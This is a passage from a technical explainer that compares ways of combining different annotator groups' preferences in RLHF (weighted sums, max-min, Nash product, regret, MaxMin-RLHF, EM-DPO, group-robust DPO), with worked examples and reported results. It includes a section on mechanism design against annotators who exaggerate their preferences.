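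The case for the weighted sum is that it counts a benefit equally whoever receives it. Someone with a 70% chance of being type 1 and a 30% chance of being type 2 would pick A if they wanted the highest expected reward. The usual objection is that a weighted sum allows any loss to a few people if enough others gain a little.

Max-min rules out that trade. Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which is to maximize the lowest individual utility. Its appeal is that nobody has to do badly so that better-off people can do even better. The objection is that it gives everyone else no weight, so it would give up any amount of type 1's reward to raise type 2's from 1 to 1.01. Leximin at least favors gains to others that don't hurt the worst-off, but the same objection applies.

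The Nash product is a compromise that responds to proportional changes in reward. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both responses average 2, but the Nash product is higher for the first. Because it depends on proportions, the Nash product needs rewards with a meaningful zero, and it does not work if rewards can be negative.

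### Rewards without a common zero or unit

Annotators' comparisons do not determine the zero point used in the table. Adding 10 to all of type 2's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged but raises type 2's reward under A to 11, so A then has the highest minimum reward. The unit is also uncertain, because type 2 annotators might care three times as much as their fitted rewards suggest but choose less carefully.

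Two other measures reduce the problem. The first is regret, which is a type's best available reward minus the reward it gets. For types 1 and 2, the regrets are 0 and 7 under A, 3 and 4 under B, and 6 and 0 under C, so B has the smallest maximum regret. The second is the probability that a type prefers a response to one drawn from a comparison set. Poddar and colleagues used this as the rescaled reward for VPL. With A, B and C as the comparison set, B scores 0.50 for type 1 and 0.49 for type 2, while A scores about 0.18 for type 2 and C scores about 0.18 for type 1.

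The next table shows which response each rule selects after a change to type 2's rewards.

| Rule | No change | Add 10 | Multiply by 3 | Divide by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum | A | A | C | A |
| Highest weighted Nash product | B | A | B | B |
| Highest minimum reward | B or C | A | B | C |
| Smallest worst regret | B | B | C | A |
| Highest minimum preference probability | B | B | B | B |

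Adding a constant to a type's rewards does not change its regret, because the best reward and the actual reward rise equally. Regret still depends on the unit of reward and on the list of alternatives. Suppose a response D is added that is worth 0 to type 1 and 14 to type 2. Type 2's regret for every other response then rises by 6, and the choice changes from B to C, although nobody would select D.

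Preference probabilities are the most stable in this example, but only because they compress strong preferences, as pooled choices do. A developer who wants to protect people with a lot at stake would lose the most important information, which is how strong those people's preferences are.

Preference data don't determine the zero point of each type's reward, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use this to argue for averaging in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. This rules out max-min and the Nash product. They recommend the average over users because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

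The result covers rules that depend only on the rewards for the response being scored. Regret also depends on the reward of the type's best response, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem assumes that the link between rewards and choices is known. If types differ in how carefully they choose, the average has no reliable unit either, as the third column of results shows.

All of these rules also need to know how the types' preferences differ, which one binary comparison per annotator generally cannot reveal.

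### Why randomizing can help

A policy can randomize between responses. Suppose it gives A with probability $q$ and C otherwise. Type 1's expected reward is then $4+6q$ and type 2's is $8-7q$. These are equal at $q=4/13$, where both are about 5.85, while no single response gives both types more than 4.

A coin flip between A and C is better than always giving B, the apparent compromise. The coin flip gives type 1 an expected reward of 7, the same as B, and type 2 an expected reward of 4.5 instead of 4. Randomizing also lowers the worst regret. If the policy gives A 46% of the time and C the rest of the time, both types have an expected regret of 3.23, compared with a worst regret of 4 under B.

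These are averages, and a type 2 user who happens to get A still receives a reward of 1. The good and bad draws roughly cancel over hundreds of everyday questions, but they can't cancel when there is a single question about a serious medical decision. In that case, B's certain reward of 4 may be the fairer choice.

Maximizing the weighted sum never requires randomization, since the average score of several responses can't exceed the best one's score. The trained policy is still random, but only because of the KL penalty. Halpern and colleagues explain that, without a KL penalty, Nash learning spreads probability over several responses when majority preferences form a cycle, but if one response beats every other, it always gives that response. A wins about 68% of comparisons with B and 70% with C, so Nash learning would always give A and leave type 2 with a reward of 1.

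### The policy loop in MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy with the highest minimum reward, less a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_k\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,r_k(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

After fitting a reward model for each type, Chakraborty and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Generate responses from the current policy and compute their average reward under each type's reward model.
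2. Find the type with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that type's reward minus the KL penalty. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small.

Suppose one type prefers short answers and the other prefers detailed ones, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the alternative at 0. If the policy gives short answers 90% of the time, the type that prefers detail has the lower average reward, 0.1, so the updates make detailed answers more common. Once detailed answers pass 50%, the other type has the lower average and the updates reverse. With small steps and a weak KL penalty, the policy ends up near an even split.

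The printed loop compares average rewards without first putting them on a common scale, so an arbitrary constant in one reward model could determine which type gets every update. The loop also averages over all prompts, so a type can do badly on medical questions if it does well enough on gift advice.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the three simulated datasets from their clustering test. The figures are win rates, the percentage of the time that GPT-4 judged a policy's answer better than the original model's. Type A is the majority in the 10:1 data.

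| Data | Type | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| P1 | B | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| P2 | A | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| P2 | B | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| P3 | A | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| P3 | B | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |
| P3 | Average | 56.67 | 54.24 | 50.50 |

MaxMin-RLHF is best compared with the policy trained on balanced data, because its reward models also trained on equal numbers of each type. Its average lead over that policy on P3 is 2.4 points. Its 6.2-point lead over the 10:1 policy reflects both the method and the extra data from the minority. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF is ahead of the balanced policy for all six types, which is encouraging, but none of the individual gaps would be convincing alone.

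It is also unclear how much the max-min objective contributed, because the comparison has no policy trained on the average of the two learned rewards. That policy would have shown whether separate reward models were enough on their own.

In the smaller film-review experiment, where a single reward had led to long positive reviews, MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. This is better than choosing at random between the two types' favorite responses, because one response suits both types. Training a new policy can produce such responses.

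### Min-max regret in EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM-DPO's type policies by minimizing the largest regret instead of maximizing the lowest reward. They have no separate reward models, so they take each type's reward from its policy $\pi_k$:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

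The unknown constant for each prompt appears in both averages and cancels. The full method treats training as a game in which one player adjusts the policy and the other shifts weight toward types with high regret. It has to generate new responses throughout training and score them with every type's policy, which is expensive, so the experiments use a lighter version:

1. Start from the reference policy, with equal weights $v_k$ on the types.
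2. Give each annotator the weight $\sum_k v_k\gamma_{ik}$, where $\gamma_{ik}$ is the annotator's responsibility for type $k$.
3. Train the policy on some batches of comparisons with a DPO loss that uses these weights.
4. Estimate each type's regret and set $v_k$ in proportion to $\exp(\eta R_k)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Then return to step 2.

Each annotator's responsibilities sum to one, so equal type weights give every annotator the same weight and the first round is ordinary DPO. Step 4 sets the weights for later rounds. Multiplicative-weights methods normally multiply the previous weight by $\exp(\eta R_k)$, so a type whose regret stays high gains weight each round, but step 4 as printed leaves out the previous weight. With $\eta=0.01$, as in the experiments, the printed step would give a type with a regret of 3.18 a weight of 0.256 and three types with no regret 0.248 each, which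 is almost the same as ordinary DPO. If the weights accumulated over all 20 rounds at that regret, the type's weight would reach 0.39. The reported improvement suggests that the code accumulates them.

| Method | Worst regret, GlobalOpinionQA | Worst regret, MPI |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret, light version | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO model | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Type policies sampled equally | 3.54 | 6.26 |

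The worst regret is 46% lower than with one DPO model on the survey data and 17% lower on the personality data. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the improvement on the personality data as almost a halving, but that is true only in comparison with equal sampling. One of the four types fitted to the personality data has a higher regret than under DPO, 1.74 instead of 1.46.

The evaluation takes both the types and their rewards from the fitted policies. A low regret therefore means that the combined policy suits the types EM-DPO found, whether or not those types match the simulated people. Several regrets are exactly zero because the method replaces negative values with zero. Negative values can occur because a type's own policy maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, so another policy that moves further from the reference can score higher on reward alone.

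Equal sampling did worse than a single DPO model on both datasets, so randomizing does not guarantee fairness. Another variant computes each type's regret under every type's policy, then chooses the sampling probabilities by solving a zero-sum game. One player picks the probabilities, and the opponent picks the type that loses most. If type 1 loses $a$ under type 2's policy and type 2 loses $b$ under type 1's, the best probability for type 1's policy is $a/(a+b)$. With losses of 6 and 7, this gives the 46% from the example with A and C.

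This variant needs no further training of language models, and Chidambaram and colleagues give a convergence guarantee for it. But it can only alternate between the existing policies. If one policy writes long positive reviews and another writes short reviews of any sentiment, the variant might never produce the short positive review that would satisfy everyone.

### Robust training with known groups

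If developers know each annotator's group, they can apply the worst-case idea directly to the training loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add the group's name to the prompt and minimize the largest group loss:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g),$$

where $D_g$ holds group $g$'s comparisons. The algorithm samples a comparison, raises the weight of its group according to the loss, and scales the policy's update by that weight. Dividing by group size stops a large group from gaining weight merely because its comparisons come up more often. When the policy has a simple log-linear form, the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

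The policy sees the group's name, so it can give different groups different responses to the same question instead of finding one shared answer. Ramesh and colleagues show that using max-min at the policy stage then changes nothing, because each group already has its own optimum. The robust loss mainly keeps the model from learning one group's preferences much less well than another's.

They tested a version with a squared loss on GlobalOpinionQA, using a 2-billion-parameter model and five countries with between 309 and 712 questions each. Over five runs, it lowered the worst country's loss and raised the lowest country's accuracy compared with ordinary training. The algorithm shifted weight toward two countries whose answers the model predicted poorly at the start, so the imbalance between countries came at least partly from some being harder to predict. In simulations with groups of different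 sizes and difficulty, weighting comparisons by inverse group size did worse than the robust method because such weighting corrects only for size.

Comparing groups by loss avoids the problem that rewards have no fixed zero, but random choices also raise the loss. A perfect model still has an average loss of 0.67 for a group that makes the same choice 60% of the time, and 0.33 for one that does so 90% of the time, so the robust objective could keep training on the first group when there is nothing left to learn. Ramesh and colleagues also concede that the method brings little benefit when groups are balanced and equally hard, and that helping the worst group often reduces average performance or the best group's performance. They propose a parameter that trades worst-case performance against the average.

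### When annotators may misreport

A welfare function also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a developer sets the share of short answers to the average of three annotators' requests. One annotator wants 70% and the other two each want 30%, so honest requests average 43%. By asking for 100%, the first annotator raises the average to 53%, which is closer to the 70% they want.

Binary comparisons leave less room for exaggeration, but annotators can still pick their preferred side more consistently than the strength of their preference warrants. In the example with A and C, type 2 loses 7 under A. If its members chose their side consistently enough to double their apparent reward gaps, the estimated loss would be 14, and min-max regret would raise the share of C from 54% to 70%.

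*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) addresses this with mechanism design, the study of rules that give people a reason to be honest. Annotators report a probability for each possible answer instead of picking one. An annotator's utility depends on how far the combined probabilities are from their own and on a cost that the mechanism imposes. Park and colleagues choose the cost so that honest reporting is best for each annotator whatever the others report, and show that their rule for combining the reports maximizes social welfare under this model.

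A standard way to set such a charge, familiar from auctions, is to make it equal to the loss a person's report causes others. If loss in the example is the squared distance from what each person wants, an honest request leaves the first annotator with a loss of 0.071 and a charge of 0.036, for a total of 0.107. Asking for 100% cuts their own loss to 0.028 but raises the charge to 0.109, for a total of 0.137, so they do better by being honest. This is difficult in practice because the developer has to know how annotators trade money or effort against the model's behavior.

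### The limits of direct losses

Separate reward models take a lot of resources to train, so it would be convenient to train a policy for the average reward directly from comparisons, as DPO does for a single reward. Shirali and colleagues examine when this is possible by looking for a consistent loss, one whose solution approaches the best policy for the average reward as the data grow.

Anonymous comparisons are not enough, but two labels from each annotator allow an approximate correction. Let $m$ be the mean reward gap across the population and $V$ its variance. The pooled choice probability is approximately

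$$\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V.$$

DPO in effect keeps only the first term. In the earlier population where 70% preferred A by 1 and 30% preferred B by 4, $m$ is −0.5 and $V$ is 5.25. The first term alone gives A a 38% chance of winning, and the correction raises this to 53%, close to the true 51.7%. The paired labels make it possible to estimate $V$.

If one annotator of every type judges each pair, a consistent loss exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The reason agreement is useful is that $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)=e^t$. If $\Delta_k$ is type $k$'s reward gap in favor of A, then

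$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\prod_k\frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)}=\exp\Big(\sum_k\Delta_k\Big).$$

The unanimous choices therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward gap is the sum of the types' gaps. With gaps of 1 and −4, B wins 95% of unanimous judgments, which matches the correct total of −3. But the two annotators agree only 28% of the time, so the loss discards most of the labels. With gaps of 4 and −4, they would agree less than 4% of the time.

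Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent direct loss can use the remaining data. A developer who wants to learn from every comparison and still reach the right policy has to train a reward model for each type, which requires more training and storage.

### Objections to max-min

Max-min gives a type with 1% of the population as much protection as one with 99%. When each type values only its own preferred answer, max-min gives each answer half the time, which lowers the share of satisfied people from 99% to 50%. Defenders of max-min can argue that this is justified when the minority has far more to lose, as with the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. But that argument depends on how much each type has to lose, which is hard to measure from comparisons. For a difference in taste, the weighted Nash product seems more reasonable. It gives each type's preferred answer in proportion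 to the type's size, so here the minority would get its answer 1% of the time.

Max-min also makes clustering errors more harmful. Suppose careless annotators form a type whose reward is 0 for every response, while all other types have positive average rewards. MaxMin-RLHF would select the careless type at every step. Because its reward is flat, only the KL penalty would affect the updates, pulling the policy back toward the reference. Min-max regret avoids this failure because a type with a flat reward has zero regret under any policy, but a type with exaggerated reward gaps can still dominate the objective. Refitting the mixture on other samples of annotators can expose some of these spurious types.

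A real type may also want answers that developers consider harmful, and max-min protects it like any other type. Developers have to decide on moral grounds whether to exclude it, because the welfare function does not determine this.

How much everyone else loses depends on how directly preferences conflict. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, the best single-reward policy for the majority type beat MaxMin-RLHF by only 0.3 to 1.1 points, well within the sampling error, and the simulated types agreed on many answers. An example that Shirali and colleagues use against DPO shows how large the loss can be. Three equally common types value short, medium and long summaries as follows.

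| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Max-min always gives the medium summary, because type 3 gets no reward from the short or long one. Types 1 and 2 each lose 3 units compared with their favorite so that type 3 avoids losing 1. Min-max regret instead gives short and long summaries equally often, so types 1 and 2 each lose an expected 2 units and type 3 loses 1.

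### Giving each type its own policy

Many of these conflicts disappear if users of different types don't have to share a policy. In the first table, serving A to type 1 and C to type 2 gives them rewards of 10 and 8, compared with 5.85 each under the max-min lottery. The system has to infer each user's type, but even if it misplaced 22% of each type, as in the earlier example with three choices per person, the expected rewards would be 8.7 and 6.5. Type 2 would do better under the shared lottery only if the system misplaced more than 31% of type 2 users.

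A shared policy is still necessary for users with no record. Shirali and colleagues add that it may be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it.

They also describe ways to serve several types without sorting users. A system can show responses from different type policies side by side, or try to find common ground in a single statement. For the necklace question, it could give the short answer first and offer the detailed one below it, which takes the reader little extra effort. This approach works less well when the types disagree about whether the model should answer at all.
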